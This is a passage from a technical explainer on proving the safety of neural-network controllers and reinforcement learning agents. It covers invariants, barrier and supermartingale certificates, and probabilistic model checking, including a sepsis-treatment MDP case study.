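- Jump to line $m$ if $c$ is zero: let $z = \max(0,\ a - c)$, which is 1 only if the machine is on line $\ell$ and $c$ is zero. Then $p$ becomes $p + a + (m - \ell - 1)\,z$.

The network computes the formulas for all lines in parallel, and only those for the current line change anything. The network has no memory, but the loop supplies one by feeding each output back as the next input. If the unsafe set is "the machine is on the last line", the closed loop reaches it exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided every safety question over unlimited time would therefore also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which is impossible.

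If the environment is complicated enough, the question of whether the agent stays safe for all time is undecidable even without a neural network. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1999 result by Koiran and Moore for this. Their own theorem shows that, with a network, the question is still undecidable when the environment is simple.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every closed loop, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. Safety over a fixed number of steps also remains decidable if the network uses ReLU units and the environment follows linear rules, possibly switching between several of them, as in simple models of cruise control. One can then check one step, then two, then three, and so on. If an unsafe run exists, this search eventually finds it, but if the loop is safe, it never ends. Schilling and Zimmermann call the problem semi-decidable for this reason.

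The construction also needs counters that can grow without limit. If a computer stored the three numbers with 32 bits each, there would be only $2^{96}$ states, and the run would eventually repeat itself. The question would then be decidable in principle, but following a run through up to $8 \times 10^{28}$ states is impractical.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

Proving safety without a time limit requires an argument that covers all steps at once. Such an argument can use an invariant, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains every initial state and no unsafe state, the closed loop is safe for all time.

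For the toy vehicle, $[2, 10]$ is such a set. From any distance $d$ of at least 2 metres, the next distance is $0.5d + 1$, so the interval $[2, 10]$ maps into $[2, 6]$, which lies inside it. The vehicle starts between 8 and 10 metres from the obstacle, so it always stays at least 2 metres away and never reaches the unsafe distances of zero or less. This proof takes a single one-step calculation, whereas the boxes of the forward analysis raised a false alarm after three seconds.

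The invariant contains distances that the vehicle never occupies. It can't be 7 metres away, for example, because the first move takes it from at least 8 metres to at most 6. This looseness is useful. The exact set of distances after $k$ seconds is

$$\left[\,2 + \frac{6}{2^k},\ 2 + \frac{8}{2^k}\,\right],$$

and each of these intervals lies entirely below the one before. An analysis that computed them exactly would find new states every second and never finish.

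With many state variables, it is often easier to describe an invariant by a function than to list its boundaries. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives every state a number. When time passes in steps, it must meet three conditions:

1. $B(s) \le 0$ for every initial state $s$.
2. $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$.
3. If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(s') \le 0$ for the next state $s'$.

The states with $B(s) \le 0$ then form an invariant. For the toy vehicle, one can use

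$$B(d) = (d-2)(d-10),$$

which is zero or negative exactly on $[2, 10]$. It is $-12$ at 8 metres, $0$ at 10 and negative in between, so the first condition holds. For every $d \le 0$ it is at least 20, so the second holds too. For the third, substituting the next distance gives

$$B(0.5d + 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}(d-2)(d-18),$$

which is zero or negative for every $d$ between 2 and 10. From 10 metres, the values along the run are $0, -16, -12, -7, -3.75$ and so on. They may rise, as long as they never rise above zero.

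The same function fails for the altered vehicle, as it should. From 2 metres, that vehicle moves to 1.9, where $B$ is positive.

If the environment includes disturbances, the third condition must hold for every disturbance. In random environments, related certificates bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if a certificate of this kind exists. If the system is safe, let $B$ be 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. This function meets all three conditions, but writing it down requires knowing the reachable set, which was the original problem. In practice, people therefore look for a certificate simple enough to find and check.

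### Trained agents verified without a time limit

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they describe as the first method for proving that such agents stay safe for all time. The method constructs an invariant by running a forward analysis until it finds no new states. It applies to systems that move in discrete steps and to policies that choose among a few actions.

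Starting from the initial set $X_0$, the method computes sets $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ that enclose the states reachable after each step. It then checks whether the newest set $X_k$ lies inside the union of all earlier ones. If it does, the union is an invariant, because the successors of its states lie in $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, all of which it contains. If the union also avoids the unsafe set, the agent is safe for all time.

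As the toy vehicle shows, enclosures that are too tight may never pass this check, while those that are too loose overlap the unsafe set. Bacci and colleagues control the looseness with templates. A template is a fixed list of directions, and every enclosure is a union of polyhedra with one face for each direction. To place a face with direction $\delta$, the method computes the largest value of $\delta \cdot s'$ over all possible next states $s'$. A template that lists only the axes produces boxes, and adding the sums and differences of pairs of variables produces octagons.

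Each of these maximisations is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every ReLU unit gets a variable that is 0 if the unit is active and 1 if it is inactive. With $x$ for the unit's weighted sum, $z$ for its output, $q$ for the new variable and $M$ for a number larger than any value in the network, the constraints are

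$$0 \le z - x \le Mq, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-q).$$

If $q = 0$, the constraints force $z = x$. If $q = 1$, they force $z = 0$ and require the sum to be zero or negative. Further constraints require the action being considered to have the highest score. The method solves a separate problem for every action, direction, polyhedron and case of the motion, such as a ball in the air or on the ground. For nonlinear equations of motion, it divides the range of the variables into cells and uses intervals to bound the result in each cell.

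People choose the directions by hand, and the researchers' cruise control problem shows how much depends on the choice. A lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and ten times a second the following car's policy selects either acceleration or braking at 1 metre per second squared. Boxes record the two cars' positions separately and don't record the gap between them, so the analysis reports a possible crash. Octagons record the gap as well as the positions. Since both cars drive on forever, every new set contains positions that no earlier set contained, and the analysis never ends.

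The template that worked limits only the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the follower's acceleration. It does not limit the cars' positions, so driving further along the road produces no new states.

For a pole balanced on a cart, the template includes the pole's angle and the speed at which the angle changes, but not the cart's position. The proof therefore allows the cart to roll any distance, which would be a gap in the specification for a laboratory with a two-metre track.

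They trained the agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, or 32 for a third task, in which the agent keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. Each verification could take up to 300 seconds:

| Task | Template | Agents proved safe | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
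| Cruise control, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, 1,000 decisions a second | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, 50 decisions a second | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Training episodes for the ball and the cars lasted at most 1,000 steps, so these proofs show that the agents stay safe beyond anything they met in training. The researchers found no strong link between the reward function they used and whether an agent was provably safe.

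The method either proves an agent safe or gives no definite answer, so some of the 17 cruise control agents it did not prove safe with sensor errors may still be safe. The results therefore do not establish Bacci and colleagues' claim that only a small fraction of the agents "remain safe" with these errors.

The cruise control setup also contains an inconsistency. As printed, the follower starts at 36 metres per second and as little as 30 metres behind the lead car. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs eight seconds to slow to the lead car's 28 metres per second, and in that time the gap shrinks by 32 metres. No agent could avoid a crash from the closest starts. At least one printed value presumably differs from the one used in the experiment, so it is unclear which initial set the 20 proofs cover.

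"For all time" here means at every step of the model, not between steps.

### Training a network to be the certificate

A hand-made template requires someone who understands the system, and so does guessing a function like $(d-2)(d-10)$. Another option is to let a neural network learn $B$. The usual procedure alternates between training and checking:

1. Train a network $B$ on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it violates one of the three conditions.
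2. Let a verifier search the whole state space for a violation.
3. If the verifier finds one, add that state to the training data and go back to the first step. If it proves that there are none, $B$ is a certificate.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many diverse problems. The training need not be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check.

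For the toy vehicle, let the candidates be straight lines, $B(d) = c - d$, and suppose training first produces $c = 5$. The initial distances get negative values and the unsafe ones positive values, as required. But the vehicle moves from 5 metres, where $B$ is 0, to 3.5 metres, where $B$ is 1.5, so the verifier returns $d = 5$ as a counterexample. If the next round of training lowers $c$ to 1.5, the procedure succeeds, because any $c$ with $0 < c \le 2$ gives a valid certificate.

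If instead each round lowers $c$ only as far as the latest counterexample requires, the values are 5, 3.5, 2.75, 2.375 and so on. They approach 2 without reaching it, and the procedure never ends, although a certificate exists.

Li and colleagues also note that CEGIS often needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which optimizes the verifier's bounds directly. This is possible with α,β-CROWN because its bounds can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights. In one example, a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

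Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, take this idea further and eliminate the separate check. Their systems move continuously, so the third condition concerns a rate of change. With $f(s)$ for the direction and speed in which the state moves, it is

$$\nabla B(s) \cdot f(s) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(s) = 0.$$

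$B$ must be falling wherever a run touches the boundary of the invariant. In every training step, the method uses zonotopes to enclose the values of $B$ over the whole initial and unsafe sets. It also encloses the boundary by splitting the state space and discarding parts where $B$ cannot be zero. The training penalty depends on the worst values in these enclosures, so when the penalty reaches zero, all three conditions hold and the proof is complete.

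The researchers tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, ten times each, and compared their method with FOSSIL, a tool based on CEGIS. Some of the results are:

| System | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (7 of 10 runs succeeded) |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (8 of 10 runs succeeded) |
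| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems. The number of variables didn't reliably predict its running time, since the slowest system had only two. The benchmarks are all small systems of equations, and none is a trained reinforcement learning policy, so the results don't show how quickly either method would find certificates for trained agents.

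Alavi and colleagues handle far larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any part of the state never lowers any part of a later state. The toy vehicle is monotone because a greater distance now never leads to a smaller distance later. The run from 8 metres therefore stays closest to the obstacle, and if it is safe, so are the runs from all other starts. For the same reason, in systems with many variables it is enough to check certain corners of each box of states instead of its whole interior.

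For a motorway model with 1,000 state variables, the method took 542 seconds on average to train and prove a certificate. The certificate shows that traffic density never exceeds 40 on any section if it starts at 5 or below and the inflow stays within limits. A network of 9,000 coupled oscillators took 396 seconds. Of the two methods used for comparison, one failed to converge within 12 hours on both systems and the other ran out of memory.

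For the oscillators, the researchers trained a controller together with the certificate, which is easier than verifying an existing controller. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not train policies to be monotone. For example, a slightly higher speed may make a policy switch from coasting to full braking, which leaves the vehicle slower a second later than if it had started at the lower speed. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but their large-scale results are for systems that were already monotone.

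### Returning to equilibrium or avoiding danger

Engineers often prove that a controller is stable, which is a different property from safety. Stability means that the system returns to an equilibrium, such as an upright pole or a drone hovering in place. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and shrinks along every run. In the discrete-time version that Li and colleagues use, it must satisfy

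$$V(s') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s)$$

for some fixed $\kappa > 0$. For the toy vehicle on $[2, 10]$, the function $V(d) = d - 2$ works. It halves every second, so $\kappa$ is 0.5, and every run approaches the equilibrium at 2 metres.

A barrier function can prove safety without showing that the system approaches an equilibrium. If the toy vehicle starts at 1.5 metres, it stands still forever, so no Lyapunov function can show that it returns to 2 metres. A barrier function can still prove that it is safe.

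Conversely, a stable system can be unsafe. For example, a robot may drive through an obstacle on the straight line to its charging station. Its distance to the station shrinks with every step, so that distance is a valid Lyapunov function. A proof of safety also needs a level $\rho$ such that the states with $V(s) \le \rho$ include the whole initial set and none of the unsafe set. Since $V$ never rises, these states form an invariant.

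The states with $V(s) < \rho$ rarely form a box, so to use a verifier that works on boxes, Li and colleagues enclose them in one. They then check that every state in the box either has $V(s) \ge \rho$ or moves to a state that is still in the box and has a sufficiently lower value. They add the requirement to stay in the box because a run could otherwise jump to a region where nobody has checked $V$.

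### When the search finds no certificate

A state can refute a candidate certificate without showing that the agent is unsafe. For the toy vehicle, the distance of 5 metres refuted $B(d) = 5 - d$, but the vehicle never collides from there. The agent may also be unable to reach the refuting state. So if a search for certificates fails, the answer is "unknown", not "unsafe".

Some checks can reject a valid certificate because they test conditions that are sufficient for validity but not necessary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for certificates made of ReLU units, so an algorithm can refute candidate certificates as well as confirm them.

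The shape of the network can decide whether training succeeds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues repeated three of their benchmarks with different networks and settings. On the Exponential system, a purely linear network failed in all ten runs under every setting, while deeper networks succeeded in up to nine. On a linear system with four variables, the purely linear network succeeded every time and the deepest one in only three to five runs. All of these systems are safe, so the search was at fault in every failed run. The researchers' success in every run of the main comparison depended on choosing a suitable network for each benchmark.

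A safe agent may also have no certificate of the required form. Suppose the toy vehicle moves continuously, with speed $\max(0,\ 0.5d - 1)$ towards the obstacle. It still approaches 2 metres and never collides, but no function $B$ meets the continuous-time conditions given above. $B$ has to be positive at the obstacle and zero or negative at 8 metres, so it must reach zero somewhere in between. At the zero nearest the obstacle, $B$ cannot be increasing with distance, and the vehicle is either standing still or moving towards the obstacle. The third condition requires $B$ to be decreasing over time at that point, but its rate of change there is zero or positive.

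Li and colleagues use a more permissive condition. They describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary, and require

$$\nabla h(s) \cdot f(s) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(s) \quad \text{wherever } h(s) \ge 0,$$

for some $\alpha > 0$. A run may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer. The function $h(d) = (d-2)(10-d)$, which is the earlier $B$ with its sign reversed, satisfies this with $\alpha = 0.5$. The left side then exceeds the right by $0.5(d-2)^2$, which is never negative.

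The stricter condition fails because the toy vehicle has no margin for error. If a slight slope pushes the vehicle towards the obstacle by one centimetre a second, a vehicle that starts at 8 metres creeps past the 2-metre point where it would have stopped and hits the obstacle after about three and a half minutes. This small error in the model invalidates a proof for all time, but not a proof for the first 20 seconds. A vehicle that backed away whenever it came closer than 2 metres would have this margin, and $B(d) = (d-1)(d-11)$ would satisfy the stricter condition.

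Better training and more permissive conditions can't remove the problem entirely, because some safe closed loops have no certificate among ReLU networks with rational weights, however large the network. Suppose two programs run side by side on a closed loop of the kind that Schilling and Zimmermann studied. One searches longer and longer horizons for an unsafe run, while the other checks every such network in turn to see whether it is a valid certificate. If every safe loop had a certificate among these networks, one of the two programs would always succeed. Safety would then be decidable for these loops, but it is known to be undecidable.

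## Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

When the environment is random, asking whether an agent can reach an unsafe state often gives a correct but useless answer. Suppose a vehicle stands on ice, 10 metres from an obstacle, and its policy is always to back away. Each second, the wheels grip with probability 2/3 and the vehicle moves a metre further away. Otherwise it slides a metre towards the obstacle. If it slides in each of the first ten seconds, it hits the obstacle, so the verdict is "unsafe". But the probability of this is only 1 in 59,049, and the probability of ever colliding is 1 in 1,024.

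Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that reachability analysis of aircraft controllers marks a system as unsafe even if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low. Computing a tighter enclosure of the reachable states doesn't help, because the unsafe states really are reachable. It is more useful to ask how likely the agent is to reach them.

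Uncertainty can enter the closed loop at several points. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) considers noisy sensors, actuators that fail to carry out the chosen action, and policies that choose actions at random. A policy can be random by design, for example so that an opponent can't predict its actions.

### Solving the Markov chain

Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain with the probabilities

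$$P_\pi(s,s') = P(s,\pi(s),s').$$

If the policy chooses at random, the chain uses the average over its actions, weighted by how often it picks each.

Take a chain in which the agent is either in a "normal" or a "warning" state until it finishes or fails. From "normal", it finishes with probability 0.5, stays with 0.4 and enters "warning" with 0.1. From "warning", it returns to "normal" with 0.9 and fails with 0.1. Let $x$ be the probability of ever failing from "normal" and $y$ the same from "warning". Looking one step ahead gives

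$$x = 0.4x + 0.1y, \qquad y = 0.9x + 0.1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.51x = 0.01$, so $x = 1/51$, or about 2.0%. The probability from "warning" is $6/51$, or about 11.8%.

Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, set up and solve these equations for much larger chains. In PRISM's language, a state is a set of variables and each line describes a transition. With 0 for "normal", 1 for "warning" and 3 for "failed", the line for "warning" is

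`[] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3);`

The user states the question in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. The query $P_{=?}(\Diamond\,\text{failed})$ returns the probability of eventually failing, and $P_{\le 0.05}(\Diamond\,\text{failed})$ returns "true" if that probability is at most 5%.

For a fixed horizon, we can apply the same one-step rule backwards, starting with zero steps remaining. The probability of failing from "normal" is 1.0% within two steps, 1.4% within three, 1.65% within four and 1.79% within five. These probabilities approach 1/51 from below. A program that stops early and uses the result for an unlimited horizon therefore underestimates the risk, which could make an unsafe agent appear safe.

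With finitely many states and known probabilities, the unlimited question is always decidable, but each state must contain everything that affects the next step. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a 6-by-6 grid while a second learning agent tried to collide with it. They then built a chain for PRISM whose states, by their description, are the agent's locations. These states leave out the opponent's location, even though whether a move ends in a collision depends on it. They also computed the probability of reaching the goal, not of colliding. Subtracting that probability from one doesn't give the collision risk, because an episode can also end when time runs out.

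### How patient records become an MDP

The AI Clinician project modeled sepsis treatment as an MDP but evaluated its policy using estimates from past records. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt that MDP as a public benchmark small enough for exact model checking.

They kept the AI Clinician's Boston records, four-hour steps, clustering and 25 dose combinations. The result has 716 states, including three for survival, death and the end of an episode. Each transition probability is a ratio of counts:

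$$P(s,a,s') \approx \frac{\text{times action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{times clinicians chose } a \text{ in } s}.$$

Choudhary's group considered the count for an action too small to use if clinicians had chosen that action fewer than 20 times in a given state. The AI Clinician had used a threshold of 5. Even 20 records are too few to estimate the probability of a rare outcome reliably. An outcome with a true probability of 5% is absent from 20 records about 36% of the time, and the model then assigns it zero probability.

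The benchmark still allows the rare actions, but gives each one the average effect of the common actions in the same state. If a policy prescribes a huge dose that clinicians almost never gave, the simulated patient does as well as one given a usual dose chosen at random. A model checker therefore can't detect that the dose is lethal. This design also explains why a policy that picks actions at random achieves 78% survival in the model, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy.

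### Model checking a sepsis policy

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied Storm to this MDP through COOL-MC, which connects model checkers to trained policies. When no policy is fixed, Storm can compute the highest and lowest probability that any policy achieves. In a four-state example from the study, one treatment saves 30% of patients at once and leaves 70% in a second state, from which 80% survive. Another kills 60% and leaves 40% in that second state. The highest survival probability is therefore $0.3 + 0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 86\%$, with the first treatment, and the lowest is $0.4 \cdot 0.8 = 32\%$, with the second.

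For the full model, the best policy achieves 87.5% survival and the worst 63.3%. Gross calls these hard bounds, which they are for the model but not for real patients. The lower bound is too optimistic because the model has no truly harmful treatments. The upper bound is probably too optimistic as well, because the best policy picks the action with the best recorded outcomes in each state, and some actions with as few as 20 records look good by luck.

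Gross then trained a policy with PPO and built its Markov chain. COOL-MC starts at the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The network had four layers of 512 units, about twice as many units as the largest controllers in the ARCH competition. Its size hardly matters because COOL-MC runs it only once per state, and the model contains no inputs between those states. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies for managing blood platelet stocks, uses the same construction.

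The chain had 717 states (Gross added an initial one) and 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the MDP. Under the trained policy, 87.5% of patients survive and 12.5% die, which matches the optimum. This is little evidence of how well ordinary training works, because Gross first trained the network to copy the optimal policy that Storm had computed, then used a shield to replace every suboptimal action during training with an optimal one. In Choudhary's experiments, without this help, PPO averaged 86% survival and an older algorithm, Sarsa, averaged 79%.

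The 12.5% is also an average over patients as they arrive at the hospital, not a bound for each of them, and some may face a far higher risk. Another of the study's results, that no policy can keep the probability of low blood pressure under 52.7%, averages over the same mix of patients. "Low" here means the lowest quarter of values, and the 52.7% includes patients whose pressure was already low on admission, which no treatment could have prevented.

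Because the chain is exact, Gross could remove one input at a time from the network and measure how much survival changed. Removing the previous four hours' fluid dose changed it most, and that dose also ranked first in 93.4% of states in a separate test that shuffled the inputs. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That is plausible, but the network only receives a few hundred fixed combinations of inputs, so it could instead be using the dose to identify the state. Either way, the policy might fail on patients for whom dose and condition are related differently.

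Gross also points out that one could compute the probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. Withholding them in this case is close to the first hazard that Festor and colleagues defined. The probability would be a more informative measure of safety than overall survival, but the study doesn't report it.

### Probabilities within bounds

Estimated probabilities are uncertain, so it is safer to give each one a range. An interval model does this. Suppose the probability $f$ of failing from "warning" lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15, and the agent otherwise returns to "normal". The equations then give

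$$x = \frac{f}{5+f},$$

which is 1.0% for $f = 0.05$ and 2.9% for $f = 0.15$. If the requirement is a risk of at most 3%, the agent meets it for every permitted value. If the requirement is 2%, the answer is unknown.

A solver for interval models finds the upper bound without such a formula. At every step, it assigns the most dangerous next state as much probability as the ranges allow, while keeping the total at 1. In the "warning" state, it assigns 0.15 to failure and 0.85 to "normal".

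Small uncertainties can grow large over long runs. If the vehicle on ice grips with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, its risk of ever colliding is between 0.02% and 1.7%. If the grip probability is 0.5, it eventually collides with probability 1.

Intervals also lose dependencies between probabilities, as boxes do between state variables. Suppose an accident requires one event with probability $f$ followed by another with probability $1-f$. If $f$ is between 0.05 and 0.15, the true probability of an accident, $f(1-f)$, is at most 12.75%. An interval model lets the two probabilities vary independently, so its upper bound is $0.15 \cdot 0.95 = 14.25\%$, which is sound but higher than necessary.

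### From continuous states to a finite model

Most robots and vehicles have infinitely many states, so PRISM can't analyze their Markov chains directly. Rounding the states takes a lot of computation and, without extra care, is unsound. Bacci's thesis includes a comparison with listing every state to three decimal places, but only for the first six time steps, because listing the states beyond that took more than five hours.

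Katz and colleagues instead divide the state space into cells and compute an upper bound for each cell. They explain the method with a slippery world in which an agent must reach a corner without falling into a pit. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with 0.1. The method has these steps:

1. Give every cell that overlaps the pit a probability of 1.
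2. For every other cell, use a neural network verifier to find all actions that the policy might take somewhere in it.
3. For each of these actions and each possible outcome, find the cells in which the agent could land, and assume it lands in the one with the highest estimate.
4. Take the action with the highest total, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose moving up could take the agent into cells with estimates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the worst cells for the other three directions have estimates of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The bound for "up" is then $0.7 \cdot 0.2 + 0.1 \cdot (0.3 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.32$. If the bound for "right" is 0.4 and the verifier can't rule out that the policy moves right in part of the cell, the whole cell gets a bound of 0.4.

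Both worst-case choices inflate the result, and smaller cells reduce the error but require more computation. Katz's group therefore splits a cell only if the policy might take more than one action in it, down to a minimum size. Before calling the verifier, they run the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, they can split the cell without the slower verifier call. They developed the method for networks loosely modelled on aircraft collision avoidance systems. It requires every action to have a finite number of random outcomes, so continuous noise would need a further approximation.

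A policy that chooses actions at random adds another difficulty, because the probability of each action varies even within a cell. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with interval models. They group states into polyhedra, much as Bacci's earlier method for unlimited time does, and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action within each group. They also compute a set that contains every state that can follow. The highest probability of failure in the resulting model is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

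Wider intervals make this bound less useful. If a policy has a 1% chance of picking a fatal action at each of ten steps, the true risk is 9.6%. But if the groups are so coarse that the analysis can only place that chance between 0 and 10%, the bound is 65%. Bacci and Parker therefore sample the policy's probabilities in a group and split the group where they vary too much.

Their bound applies to the worst start state, whereas the sepsis study averages over arriving patients. The printed formula takes the smallest probability over the start states rather than the largest, but this is evidently a slip, since the theorem covers every start state. As with yes-or-no verification, a high probability may not be caused by the policy. Bacci's thesis includes a bouncing-ball task in which every policy fails from some initial states because the piston can't reach the ball.

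### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can bound the probability without cells or a finite model of the run. The barrier certificates for non-random systems must hold for every disturbance. Here it is enough that the function does not rise on average. Let $V$ assign a number to every state such that

1. $V(s) \ge 0$ everywhere,
2. $V(s) \ge 1$ on the unsafe set, and
3. the expected value of $V$ after one step from any safe state $s$ is at most $V(s)$.

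Then the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from $s_0$ is at most $V(s_0)$. To see why, freeze every run at the moment it enters the unsafe set. By the third condition, the average of $V$ over all runs after $k$ steps is still at most $V(s_0)$. Runs that have become unsafe contribute at least 1 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. So

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } k \text{ steps}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[V(s_k)] \ \le\ V(s_0).$$

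The bound holds for unlimited time because $k$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The certificate is named after the supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

For the vehicle on ice, $V(d) = 2^{-d}$ works, where $d$ is the distance in metres. It is at least 1 for $d \le 0$, and its expected value after one second is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{-(d+1)} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{-(d-1)} = 2^{-d}.$$

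From 10 metres, the risk is therefore at most $2^{-10}$, the 1 in 1,024 given at the start. For the chain with the "warning" state, one can guess $V = 0.02$ for "normal", 0.12 for "warning", 1 for "failed" and 0 for "finished". The expected value of $V$ after one step is $0.4 \cdot 0.02 + 0.1 \cdot 0.12 = 0.02$ from "normal" and $0.9 \cdot 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118$ from "warning", so $V$ does not rise in expectation from either state. This proves, without solving any equations, that the probability of reaching "failed" from "normal" is at most 2%.

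Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network $V$ to be such a function. Their certificates also prove that the agent reaches a target, which requires the expected value of $V$ to fall by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ per step until the agent arrives. Because $V$ is non-negative, it can't fall forever, so the run must end at the target or at a high value of $V$. They scale $V$ to be at most 1 on the initial set and at least $1/(1-p)$ on the unsafe set, which gives a success probability of at least $p$.

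As in other certificate searches, a learner proposes a network and a verifier looks for violations. The hard part is checking an average over random outcomes. To bound this average, the verifier divides the noise into intervals, bounds $V$ on each and weights the bounds by probability. It does this only at grid points, where it requires an expected decrease of more than $\tau K$, with $\tau$ the grid spacing and $K$ a limit on how fast the quantities involved can change between points. This margin ensures that $V$ also decreases in expectation at the states between grid points. As with splitting, the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables.

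The researchers tested three small tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a time limit of three hours. The table gives the highest success probability they could prove. "Joint training" means that the method changed the policy together with the certificate.

| Task | Extension of an earlier method | Joint training after 100 rounds of PPO | Fixed policy after 20 rounds | Joint training after 20 rounds |
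|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | No proof | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | No proof | No proof |
| Collision avoidance | No proof | 90.4% | No proof | 80.9% |

The method verified none of the policies it was not allowed to change. Those policies had little training and may have been unsafe, so the method might still verify a good fixed policy. But its successes support designing a policy and its proof together, not checking an agent that someone else has trained. The guarantees are also lower bounds that depend on the search. On the linear system, the policy with less initial training ended up with the better guarantee.

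A guarantee of about 90% leaves a possible failure rate of 10%, which is far too high for a car. A higher guarantee needs a steeper function, which in turn needs a finer grid. For $p = 0.999999$, $V$ has to rise from 1 on the initial set to a million on the unsafe set, while its logarithm rises only from 0 to 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) therefore uses certificates based on the logarithm. For systems that evolve in continuous time, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gives a corresponding proof rule and checks the trained networks with interval bounds.

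### How small risks add up

Some methods bound only the risk of a single decision. Marzari and colleagues describe one, PT-LiRPA, that bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a region of inputs. Such a number can look reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of decisions. If an agent fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at every step, independently of what happened before, its risk over 10,000 steps is

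$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

An agent that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To keep the total risk of reaching an unsafe state over those steps at 1%, the risk per step must be about one in a million.

The estimate for the whole run depends on the assumption that steps fail independently. If the failures all come from one hidden defect, present in one vehicle out of 10,000, that vehicle may fail at every step while the others never fail. The risk is then 1 in 10,000 both per step and over the whole run. If instead no two steps can fail in the same run, the risks of the individual steps add up to 100%. When nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, only this sum is a safe upper bound.

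The same arithmetic applies to whole missions. An agent with a 1-in-51 risk per mission has about an even chance of at least one failure in 35 independent missions. For the collision avoidance task, the 90.4% guarantee for one trip falls to 36% for ten trips in a row.

Any constant risk per step, however small, leads to failure with probability 1 over unlimited time. The risk for the vehicle on ice stays at 1 in 1,024 only because the vehicle tends to move further away, which makes a collision less and less likely. The risk for a delivery robot that passes the same staircase every day doesn't fall in this way, so a limit on its total risk makes sense only if its operator states a period, such as one year.

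## When the model of the environment is missing or wrong

A safety proof covers only the modelled closed loop, and even an unmodelled slope that pushes the toy vehicle one centimetre a second towards the obstacle invalidates its proof for unlimited time. Suppose the floor is steeper and the vehicle drifts $w$ metres each second, with $w$ up to 0.1. Its next distance is then

$$d' = d - \max(0,\ 0.5d - 1) - w, \qquad 0 \le w \le 0.1.$$

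The worst run starts 8 metres from the obstacle, with the full drift every second. After five seconds the vehicle is 1.99 metres away and the policy has stopped moving it. It then slides 10 centimetres closer each second, is 9 centimetres away after 24 seconds and hits the obstacle in the 25th. Even an analysis that included the drift would return "safe" if it covered only 24 steps.

### How much error a proof tolerates

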